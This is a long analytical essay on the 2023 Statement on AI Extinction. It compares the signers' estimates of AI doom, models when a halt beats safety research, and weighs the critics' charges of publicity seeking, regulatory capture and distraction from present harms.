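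In April 2023, Christiano published several estimates in a blog post called "My views on 'doom'". He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at close to 50 percent. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent, and the chance of a disaster that kills most or all people at about the same, with some overlap between the two. A few days later The Independent ran a story headlined "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". A reader would naturally have taken the 50 percent as his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, but that estimate was less than half as high.

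Hinton has also given two estimates, but for a different reason. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said his own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent. He lowered that to between 10 and 20 percent after taking into account what other people thought, so a journalist could honestly quote either number.

Bengio told ABC News in July 2023 that he saw about a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives slightly more than 25 percent, so he may also have allowed for the possibility that such an attack would fail. His figure includes deliberate misuse by people, which could happen even if researchers solved alignment completely.

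The table gives ten signers' estimates, from lowest to highest as far as the ranges allow.

| Signer | Estimate | What it covers | Where and when | What the signer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, University of Texas | 2% | Doom, with no definition given | Second-hand, in a comment on the statement's announcement, 2023 | Safety research, which he was then doing at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% | Doom; the higher figure leaves out other people's opinions | Question-and-answer session, June 2024 | Much more work on safety |
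| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome, including through human misuse | ABC News, July 2023 | A pause and new regulation |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios, September 2025 | Building the most capable models and studying their safety |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | Doom, with no definition given | Fast Company, July 2023 | Alignment research and slower deployment |
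| Paul Christiano | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of powerful AI | His blog, April 2023 | Alignment research that reduces the risk bit by bit |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Doom, if someone builds superintelligence | Social media post, 2026 | Alignment research |
| Connor Leahy | Over 90% | Doom, with no definition given | Future of Life Institute interview, November 2024 | A halt |
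| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Doom; he expects everyone to die | Press reports, undated | An indefinite worldwide halt |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | Doom within the next hundred years | Interviews and posts, 2024 | Stopping development |

Aaronson's figure is the least reliable. A commenter in the *Statement on AI Extinction* thread wrote that Aaronson had "just" given 2 percent, but did not say where or what he had meant by it. In a 2026 interview, Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50 percent for all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. His opinion may have changed a lot in three years, or he may have been answering a different question.

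Some other people's estimates date from well before or after the statement. Lists of estimates often give 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also signed, but he gave that answer in 2011, twelve years before the statement. Hendrycks's estimate was above 80 percent by December 2023, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Krueger, who had the original idea of a single sentence, has since given 75 percent. On these figures, the two people who proposed and organised the statement expect disaster, though many optimists signed it.

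Altman and Hassabis have avoided giving a number for the risk. Altman said in 2025 that it was big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis said in 2024 that it was above zero and worth careful research. Either remark could serve as a paraphrase of the statement.

### Why the numbers don't predict the policies

Everyone in the table with an estimate above 90 percent wants to stop, but among the rest, higher estimates do not always go with support for more drastic measures. Bengio, whose estimate was about 20 percent, signed a letter asking for a pause, while Christiano and Irving, at 50 percent, worked on alignment and did not make a halt their main cause.

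One explanation is that P(doom) mixes two of the questions that the first section separated. It depends on how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be, but also on whether people will manage to align it. Suppose two signers agree that someone will build superintelligence with a probability of 90 percent, and that a misaligned one would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 90 percent. The optimist thinks alignment will fail 10 percent of the time, and the pessimist thinks it will fail 95 percent of the time. Then

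optimist: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.10 ≈ 8 percent

pessimist: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 77 percent.

They disagree only about tractability, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than nine. Both could honestly sign the statement. Someone who saw only the two estimates might wrongly conclude that the optimist thinks superintelligence is harmless.

In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an OpenAI employee who put his own P(doom) at 70 percent argued that a year's delay is worth it if it lowers P(doom) by more than two percentage points, even if we care only about people alive today. He assumed that about 2 percent of people die every year. If a safe superintelligence would end those deaths, then each year of delay means the deaths of 2 percent of the people now living. He thought a reduction of more than two points would be very easy to achieve starting from 70 percent, and that even someone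 at 10 percent should probably accept a delay of a few years.

His argument puts a limit on how long a delay anyone should accept. If *p* is a person's P(doom) and *d* is the share of people who die each year, then a delay of *T* years costs about *dT* and can reduce the risk by *p* at most. The delay can only be worth it if

*T* ≤ *p*/*d*.

With *d* at 2 percent, someone at 70 percent could accept up to 35 years, someone at 10 percent up to 5 years, and someone at 2 percent up to one year. The true death rate is a little under 1 percent, so all these limits should be more than twice as long. If we also count the people who would be born later, the limits become far longer, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

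These are upper limits. The right delay could be much shorter, because a person would reach the limit only if waiting removed the whole risk. If researchers would learn almost nothing during the delay, even someone who puts the risk at 70 percent gains little from it, unless the delay is permanent. Another commenter objected that people at 10 percent who join a coalition to delay AI can't control how long the delay lasts, so they may prefer not to start one. He added that many people, such as Aaronson, were below 10 percent anyway.

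The OpenAI employee replied that no one familiar with the field could reasonably give an estimate of 10 percent or less. The discussion had now moved from strategy back to the size of the risk, on which the statement's signers had supposedly agreed.

### Who did not sign

Yann LeCun was the most conspicuous absence. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, and he had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2015. But that letter did not mention extinction, and LeCun thought AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. In 2024 his P(doom) was below 0.01 percent.

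Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, did not sign either. In a reply that week, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the existential risks to large parts of humanity that came to his mind. He expected AI to help with all of them, so he wanted it to go "faster, not slower". LeCun and Ng were sceptics, and no rewording would have won them over if the statement still put extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war.

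Two Meta employees signed, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, but nobody from the company's leadership did. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, did not sign either. No signer listed Apple, Amazon or the chipmaker Nvidia as an employer.

Elon Musk did not sign either, but for a different reason, since he had warned about the risk for years and had signed the pause letter. Two co-founders of his company xAI are on the list. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed that CAIS could not reach him, or had not asked him because he was too controversial.

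Meta's absence matters for an argument that Katja Grace, a signer and the lead researcher at AI Impacts, was making at the time. She wrote in TIME that the race to build AI was not really like an arms race. She compared it to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone can reach the riches by walking carefully. If somebody sprints, the ice may break and the sprinter will drown with everyone else, so even a selfish person has reason to walk. The trouble starts when one person thinks that someone else might be about to sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully himself.

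In an ordinary arms race, each side does best by racing whatever the other side does, but on thin ice, each person does best by walking if he can trust the others to walk. Grace concluded that moving slowly might be best for an individual, and that people had barely explored ways to coordinate. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were useful for coordination because each could now point out that the other two had publicly acknowledged the danger.

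But the argument only works on people who believe that AI puts humanity at risk. LeCun believed it did not, and he worked for Meta, which had enough money and computing power to compete with the other three companies. A laboratory head who accepted every word of the statement could therefore still give Meta as his reason for racing to build AI.

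## What the sentence commits a signer to, and what it leaves open

Anyone who signed the statement accepted that the risk of extinction from AI is more than negligible and that it deserves public effort. They did not have to accept any particular probability, date, cause or remedy, or any view about who should act.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, and the sentence doesn't specify by how much. The economist Garett Jones, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #14*, called it "a very careful word", because cutting a small risk in half certainly counts. Mowshowitz, who had signed, agreed that this leaves room for a very small risk, but he thought that was the point. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent and some policy halves it. With about 8 billion people alive, the policy saves 40 million lives on average, which would justify a great deal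 of effort.

The word also implies that the risk can be reduced at least somewhat, since making that a priority would otherwise be pointless. A complete fatalist therefore should not sign. Yudkowsky could sign because he thought a halt would help, even though he expected little from research. In the example of the cracked dam, applying cement and draining the reservoir would both count as mitigation.

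"Risk of extinction" is narrower than "existential risk", the term many researchers prefer, because it leaves out permanent dictatorship and other disasters that people might survive. In the next issue of his newsletter, *AI #15*, Mowshowitz argued that "extinction" was still the better word for most readers because they understand it at once, and that it had clearly increased the statement's impact. The phrase includes no number or date, so a signer who expects the danger in five years and another who expects it in fifty can both accept it, though the second has much more time to find out whether research works.

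"From AI" leaves open how AI would cause extinction. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* noted that the letter did not explain how AI would become a threat to humanity, and listed several possibilities that Hendrycks had emailed. Malicious people could use AI to design biological weapons deadlier than any natural pandemic, or deliberately release an AI system that tries to harm humanity. Or people might hand over more and more of the economy to AI to stay competitive, until they could no longer shut it down.

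These dangers need different remedies. Alignment, if it means obedience, does nothing to stop a terrorist who wants a pathogen, since an obedient system would help him make one. It also does little to stop companies from handing over control because their competitors are doing so. None of Hendrycks's examples was quite the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where the developers mean well.

The phrase "should be a global priority" leaves open who should act. Altman could take it as support for an international safety agency, and Yudkowsky as support for governments shutting down the largest training runs. The Center for AI Safety named the AI industry and the world's governments in its press release, but the signers endorsed only the sentence.

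The phrase is also "a global priority", which leaves room for others. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed, although the sentence does not mention climate change. When Fortune asked him whether this might distract from climate change, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

George McGowan, another commenter in *AI #14*, thought this was the strongest statement that all the important signatories would accept. On his account, the organisers had to suit the wording to the least worried person whose name they needed, so we can infer something about that person's views from its mildness, but very little about the views of the most worried signers.

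### How the same premise leads to opposite strategies

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist estimate the risk of extinction as follows. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | If nobody acts | With safety research | With a halt | Further reduction from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Pessimist | 95% | 94% | 20% | 74 points |

Both can honestly sign the statement, since each sees a serious risk and knows of a way to reduce it. The optimist expects research to remove 8 of her 10 points. A halt would remove one more, but people would have to give up, or at least wait for, whatever AI could do for medicine and living standards. She may well think one point isn't worth that. The pessimist expects research to remove almost none of the risk and a halt to remove a great deal of it.

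Some people are as pessimistic as his 94 percent suggests. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The pessimist can still have some hope. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls for an immediate halt and adds that "it's not too late to change course".

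To find where each person's recommendation changes, let *r* be the risk that remains with research and *h* the risk that remains with a halt. Let *c* be the cost of the halt, measured as the number of percentage points of extinction risk that a person would accept to avoid it. Then they should favour a halt if

*r* − *h* > *c*.

If both put a halt's downside at 5 points, the optimist should oppose the halt and the pessimist should support it. They will disagree whenever the downside is between 1 and 74 points. Below that range both would want a halt, and above it neither would.

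This inequality does not include the risk if nobody acts, which is what the statement is about. If the drawbacks of a halt are equivalent to 5 percentage points of risk, someone who starts at 10 percent, like the optimist, should still support a halt if they think it will lower the risk to 2 percent and research will lower it only to 9, a difference of 7 points. Someone who starts at 95 percent should oppose a halt if they think it will lower the risk to 1 percent and research will lower it to 2, because the halt gains only 1 point. This is another reason the signers' P(doom) was a poor guide to the policies they wanted.

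If the drawbacks of a halt still count as 5 points of risk, the optimist should change her mind if research would leave a risk of more than 6 percent. Research would then achieve less than half of what she expected. The pessimist is harder to persuade. He should give up on a halt only if research could bring the risk below 25 percent, or if a halt would still leave it above 89 percent.

Many people do not know which of the two is right. Suppose someone assigns probability *w* to the pessimist's numbers being correct and 1 − *w* to the optimist's. On average, a halt then gains 74*w* + (1 − *w*) points. If the downsides of a halt amount to 5 points, they should favour it once *w* exceeds about 5.5 percent, so they can think the pessimist is almost certainly wrong and still agree with his policy. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the downsides. If they amount to 30 points, *w* has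 to exceed about 40 percent.

A fixed cost is also too simple, because people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they survive. Suppose a future without advanced AI has a value of 1, a future with it has a value of *V*, and extinction has a value of 0. If the halt is permanent, it is better whenever

1 − *h* > (1 − *r*)*V*, or *V* < (1 − *h*)/(1 − *r*).

For the optimist, the limit is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so she should oppose a permanent halt if AI would make the future more than about 1 percent better. For the pessimist, the limit is 0.80/0.06, or about 13, so he should support a halt unless AI would make the future more than about 13 times as good. They could agree, for example, that a world with safe AI would be twice as good as one without it, and still disagree about a permanent halt. A temporary halt would sacrifice less, because people would still get the benefits later.

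These figures assume that the halt holds. Suppose it might fail because careful developers stop and careless ones carry on in secret, returning the risk to what it would be if nobody acted. If *q* is the chance that the halt holds, the optimist expects to gain *q* × 1 point and lose (1 − *q*) × 8. Even if the halt had no other drawbacks, she should want one only if *q* is above 89 percent. The pessimist expects so little from research that he has only one point to lose from a failed halt. With the other drawbacks set at 5 points, he should want a halt if *q* is above 8 percent.

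Two people can disagree about a halt because they disagree about alignment, the benefits of AI, or whether governments can enforce a ban. The statement settles none of these questions.

### The dispute over "alongside"

"Alongside" could mean that extinction from AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, or that it is about as serious. Many readers took it the second way. Roose reported in the New York Times that industry leaders wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, also thought he had signed a claim that the risks were similar. The Center for AI Safety encouraged this reading with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks asked for the "same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

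Pessimists think this comparison understates the danger of AI, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In the forum discussion *If you leave 1,000 − 10,000 humans alive*, one participant expected hundreds of millions of people to survive a worldwide nuclear war, and thought that even one small group could probably rebuild the species. Another view was that any species reduced to so few members is in serious danger of dying out.

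Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the statement, had compared these risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI is three times too high and his figure for nuclear war is three times too low, AI is still about 11 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. Errors of the same size would put engineered pandemics ahead of AI, so his ranking of those two is much less secure.

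Others think Ord's estimate for nuclear war is too high. One calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year. Over a century, this is more than a million times lower than Ord's figure, although his also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that Ord's estimate was too high, but thought the post understated the other damage from a nuclear war, which could make a later extinction more likely. Such a war could wreck international cooperation, destroy features of liberal democracy that might not return, or lead countries to release biological weapons.

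The defence of "alongside" is that a list of priorities need not rank its items. A hospital can tell people to come in immediately for either a heart attack or a broken leg without claiming that the two are equally likely to kill them. Jones thought naming both pandemics and nuclear war allowed for a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz answered that the sentence contained no claim that the outcomes were similar, and that "extinction" left no ambiguity about the outcome for AI.

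This is right about the wording, but the comparison is also more reasonable if we count deaths instead of chances of extinction. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people, and a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 100 million from nuclear war and 80 million from AI, so a person who cares only about people now alive could reasonably put the two risks side by side. A person who also counts everyone who might live in later centuries would consider AI far worse, because the survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants. Two people who agreed on every probability could therefore still disagree about "alongside", because part of the dispute is about ethics.

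But the defence does not remove the pessimist's practical worry. Governments must divide their money and attention among the risks on a list, and they may handle a new risk the way they already handle the others. They have mostly tried to manage the risk of nuclear war while keeping their weapons. Yudkowsky did not want countries to manage superintelligence this way, because he expected the first superintelligence to kill everyone. His TIME article shows that he did not consider the two dangers equal, but he could still sign the sentence because signing it does not require believing that they are.

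### How far the signers had an "incompletely theorized agreement"

People often act together without agreeing on why. Suppose one town councillor wants a lower speed limit to protect children, and another wants it because the traffic keeps him awake. They can both vote for 20 miles an hour without persuading each other. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

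Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy two years before the statement. They say such an agreement suits people who are unlikely to settle their theoretical disagreement soon but urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible.

Stix and Maas wanted to help researchers worried mainly about AI's present harms cooperate with those worried about more advanced systems. One of their examples is norms for publishing research that people could misuse. The first group might want more caution because language models can spread misinformation, and the second because it fears the open release of much more powerful systems. They could support the same rule without agreeing on which danger matters more. Stix and Maas thought the two groups could also cooperate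 on military AI, disinformation, and systems that manipulate citizens.

The signers met both conditions that Stix and Maas describe, because nobody had a way to settle the dispute about the first critical try and most of those involved thought the problem was urgent. But Sunstein describes parties who agree on what to do for different reasons, whereas the signers agreed on a reason to act and disagreed about what to do. It is as if the councillors had declared traffic a priority when one wanted to widen the road and the other wanted to close it.

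The difference matters because of how Stix and Maas think experts influence policy. They describe how scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences, partly because the group strongly agreed on concrete policy goals. A statement that preventing nuclear war should be a priority would not have had the same effect, because supporters of missile defence could have signed it too.

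Stix and Maas also warned about agreements that stop at vague principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", without reaching a specific policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because people lose some of their ability to discuss their differences openly and get no policy in return. The statement fits half of this description, since it contains no policy but its preamble invited discussion. It also did not need a policy to create common knowledge.

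Another of their warnings applies more directly. People who set aside their disagreements may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. In the optimist and pessimist example, it breaks down when somebody proposes a halt with a downside of between 1 and 74 points.

Some proposals from the weeks after the statement were closer to Sunstein's model. *AI #15* quotes Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who told people worried about extinction to stop gloating about media attention and build coalitions. He said many sceptics supported liability, audits, reports on the largest training runs and money for safety research. Daniel Eth, another researcher, was surprised not to see more people who rejected the risk of extinction but still supported audits and licences.

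CAIS soon highlighted three proposals of this kind: legal liability for harm, closer regulation of how companies develop AI, and human oversight of automated systems. It took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act. For example, a person could support liability for either of two reasons CAIS gave: it could help the victims of misinformation and biased algorithms, and it would give companies a reason to take safety seriously from the start.

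Mowshowitz supported taking what was available, but he noticed that the three proposals were aimed more at everyday harms than at extinction. Shavit had urged people to accept three-quarters of a loaf, and Mowshowitz asked whether the proposals amounted to that much or to "almost nothing" for survival. The answer again depends on how tractable the risk is. An audit that removes half of the risk an optimist sees might remove only one percentage point of the risk a pessimist sees. The pessimist could still vote for the audit but would keep asking for a halt.

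## June 2023: disputes over whether the signatures showed real agreement

Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote on his blog that he did not believe its main claim, that AI posed a risk of human extinction. That week, critics accused the company heads who signed of seeking publicity or influence over regulation, and researchers who had not signed complained that the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. If these critics were right, the signatures showed much less agreement than they appeared to.

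### What Schneier thought he had signed

The press coverage surprised Schneier. When he agreed to sign, he was thinking of a talk he had given at a security conference that spring. He had argued there that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and had listed AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons among the dangerous technologies. He put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and thought that asking people to spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

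Schneier thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but he expected plenty of warning. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that long before anyone builds a malevolent superintelligence, people will have to deal with machines that are merely annoying. Yudkowsky argues, in his point about the first critical try, that nobody can rely on such a warning. So although both men had signed the statement, they disagreed about the stakes and about what people could learn from weaker systems.

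It is hard to say how many others read the statement as Schneier did. Some signers certainly meant "extinction". Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, said "this mainstreams extinction", according to SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity, risk should be 'global priority'*. Other signers' views are less clear. Scott Niekum, who runs a laboratory for safe AI and robotics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR that the threats ranged from near-term effects on minorities to longer-term catastrophe, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. He could sign the statement honestly, but we cannot tell from this how much the possibility of extinction mattered to him.

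Few of the pause letter's early signers who spoke to the MIT students had agreed with all of it, which gives some reason to doubt that signatures on the statement showed real agreement. But the pause letter was long and made many demands. The statement has 22 words and "extinction" is the fifth, so most signers probably noticed it.

A researcher could ask a random sample of 30 signers what they took the statement to claim, without mentioning extinction first. If none of them had read it as Schneier did, that would be good evidence that fewer than a tenth of all signers had. If a tenth had, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The researcher could also send some new invitees the full statement and others a version without "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". If far fewer people signed the shorter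 version, the comparison had probably attracted people who did not care much about the rest of the statement.

A lack of public retractions would not prove that the signatories agreed with the statement. Schneier had a popular blog and was willing to admit a mistake in public, but a professor who noticed the same mistake could keep quiet. This limits what the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could achieve by creating common knowledge. Everyone could see that Schneier had signed, but until 1 June they would have been wrong about what he believed.

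### The charge of publicity

On the day of the release, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported two suspicions about the executives' motives. Times columnist Brian Merchant had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions about its funding.

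Wong (2023) developed both suspicions three days later in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic. Emily Bender, who had also criticised the pause letter, told him that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". A technology that might end humanity sounds like one that investors should not miss. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance, called the warning "really sophisticated PR" from a company going "full speed ahead" with the technology it warned about. Altman did sometimes combine fear with salesmanship. Quartz noted that in the same interview he had called himself "scared" of AI and praised it as the greatest technology humanity had yet developed.

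Advertising as a motive explains the executives' signatures better than the rest of the list. Most of the early signers were professors with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had just left Google. Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop companies like OpenAI from training larger models, so he had little reason to advertise for them. Professors can have other motives, such as attention or research money. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that warning about extinction also lets academics avoid nearer problems that they help cause and could address. That accusation is different from the one about advertising, and it does not fit Yudkowsky either.

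Some of the executives had also worried about extinction before they had companies to promote. Wong acknowledged that Altman had written about the threat before he helped found OpenAI. Shane Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral thesis before he co-founded DeepMind. Neither man could have invented the concern in 2023 to sell a chatbot, though they might have repeated it that May because it was useful.

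How much an executive's signature tells us about his beliefs depends on how many cynics would have signed too. Imagine that an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an executive sincerely fears extinction, and that 90 percent of sincere executives would sign. If 60 percent of executives who cared only about money would also sign, the observer should raise his estimate to

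0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 percent.

If only 10 percent of the money-minded executives would sign, his estimate should rise to 90 percent. So the better the statement was for business, the less we learn from an executive's signature.

There is some evidence that the warnings were not especially good for business. The heads of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia all had AI products or chips to sell, and none of them signed. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a company that sells language models, called spending all our time on debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time". If fear of extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, more of the people selling it would presumably have signed. The warnings may even have harmed the companies later. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece looking back at the statement, describes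 founders who seem baffled that the public believed them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. An established company might be happy to accept costly rules because they can hurt small companies more than large ones. A licence that costs $10 million a year takes 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

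Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, had a similar fear. She told Wong that the proposal for a new AI agency was "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency and leave it with little real power. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, added that such an agency would take decades to establish. Wong argued that AI could meanwhile become so entrenched in companies and institutions that regulating it would be much harder.

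Other critics thought the companies wanted to avoid strict rules. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recounts that Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Altman's own remarks gave such critics some support. A few days after he asked the US Senate for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave.

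These theories make different predictions. A company that wants to keep out competitors should favour expensive rules that it can afford to follow, while a company that wants to be left alone should favour weak rules or none. Altman's behaviour fits a mixture of both motives, but it also fits sincerely wanting some rules and disliking others.

The list of absentees does less to answer this charge than the charge of publicity. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had some of the most capable models, so they might have gained from licences for large models, whereas Meta was further behind and might have lost. The pattern of signatures among the companies is therefore roughly what we would expect if the executives were sincere, and roughly what we would expect if they wanted a barrier to competition. (People who made the accusation could have interests as well, since investors in smaller AI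 companies also stood to gain from lighter rules.)

The professors and pessimists on the list show that people could support the statement without hoping to gain from regulation, but their signatures are not evidence of the executives' motives. Hendrycks told Wong that the executives' signatures could be a sign of genuine concern, but he could not guarantee it either. Elon Musk's company xAI, which launched in July, named Hendrycks its safety adviser, according to TIME. This does not show that he organised the statement for a company's benefit, but it made the companies and their critics harder to tell apart.

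Bender asked why the executives were still building AI if they believed it was so dangerous, a question she thought remained even if they were sincere. In a blog post defending the statement, Soroush Pour, a technologist on a sabbatical to study the risk, gave the usual answer that less careful competitors would build it anyway, and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. His argument excuses a company for continuing while its rivals do, but not for opposing a rule that would make everyone stop together. We can therefore learn more about the executives from how they responded to binding rules than from their signatures. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* that by April 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all spending money on politics to influence such rules.

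### Objections from people outside the agreement

On the day the statement came out, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They denied that avoiding extinction from AI was a global priority, because they thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They did not deny that a future AI system might wipe out humanity.

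Lazar and his colleagues argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Safety researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for eliminating them. If the signers instead believed that dangerous AI was some way off and required an unforeseeable scientific advance, then more urgent risks deserved more attention. AI was already causing more concentrated harm, they wrote, and they expected it to worsen inequality and undermine freedom. Lazar and his colleagues thought most signers held this second belief, and Schneier agreed, but they had no survey to support their guess.

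Yudkowsky would accept much of Lazar and his colleagues' reasoning about the immediate danger, since he also thought that people who believed in it should want to shut down the largest training runs. Lazar and his colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted "god-like AI", which supporters of a halt could also ask. Their argument was hardest to answer for the optimists among the signers, who considered the danger serious and kept building AI.

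Pour answered that a problem can be urgent because it takes a long time to solve, even if the danger is far away. For example, if dangerous AI is 20 years off and learning to align it takes 25 years, people should have started five years ago. He also cited forecasts by Hassabis and Hinton that AI might match humans within 10 or 20 years. This is a good answer if researchers know what to work on. But if the danger depends on an advance nobody can foresee, as Lazar and his colleagues supposed, much of the early work may turn out to be useless. This is a slightly different form of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about what people can learn from weaker systems.

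Lazar and his colleagues also thought that "risk of extinction from AI" suggested an AI system acting by itself. They considered a "rogue human" with AI's help far more likely to cause such harm, and much sooner. Hendrycks would have agreed that this was a danger, since his own list of ways AI could cause extinction included malicious use. Lazar's group objected more strongly to the power of AI leaders, warning against "Prometheans" who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. The group feared that the regulations these leaders proposed would strengthen their hold on the technology.

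Andrew Ng disputed the danger more directly, writing in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction. He thought regulators would have less time for privacy and competition law if they worked on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing. He compared the fear to past panics about elevators and recorded music. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, and promised to talk to people who disagreed with him. At the end of October he still thought the danger was vastly exaggerated, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown*.

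Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had spent months urging caution about AI but was not very worried about extinction, because "the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). CAIS could hardly have set out concrete scenarios in a one-sentence statement.

Yann LeCun accepted that AI would reach human level but did not fear it. His reason, given in a public debate with Bengio, was that "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This is mostly a claim about tractability, because it assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and that all of them will hold back. Someone can therefore reject the stakes because he is very optimistic about the solution, so LeCun's disagreement with the optimists who signed was partly a matter of degree.

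Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, objected to the people behind the warning and the ideas that motivated them. Gebru criticised the focus on AI acting on its own, particularly by the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements have roots in eugenics, and that their followers' fear of extinction is tied to a vision of the future that most people never chose.

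Where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true, and people who aren't longtermists can also object to the deaths of 8 billion people. But Gebru and Torres were also asking who gets to decide which risks matter, and people cannot answer that by estimating P(doom). Sætra and Danaher usefully distinguished judging how large a risk is from judging the political effects of talking about it. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction is 1 percent and still disagree about whether a statement signed by company heads does more good than harm.

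### Whether the warning distracted from present harms

Hendrycks answered the charge of distraction by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He called misinformation, systemic bias and cyberattacks important and urgent risks too. CAIS soon gave this some support by promoting proposals from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had co-founded.

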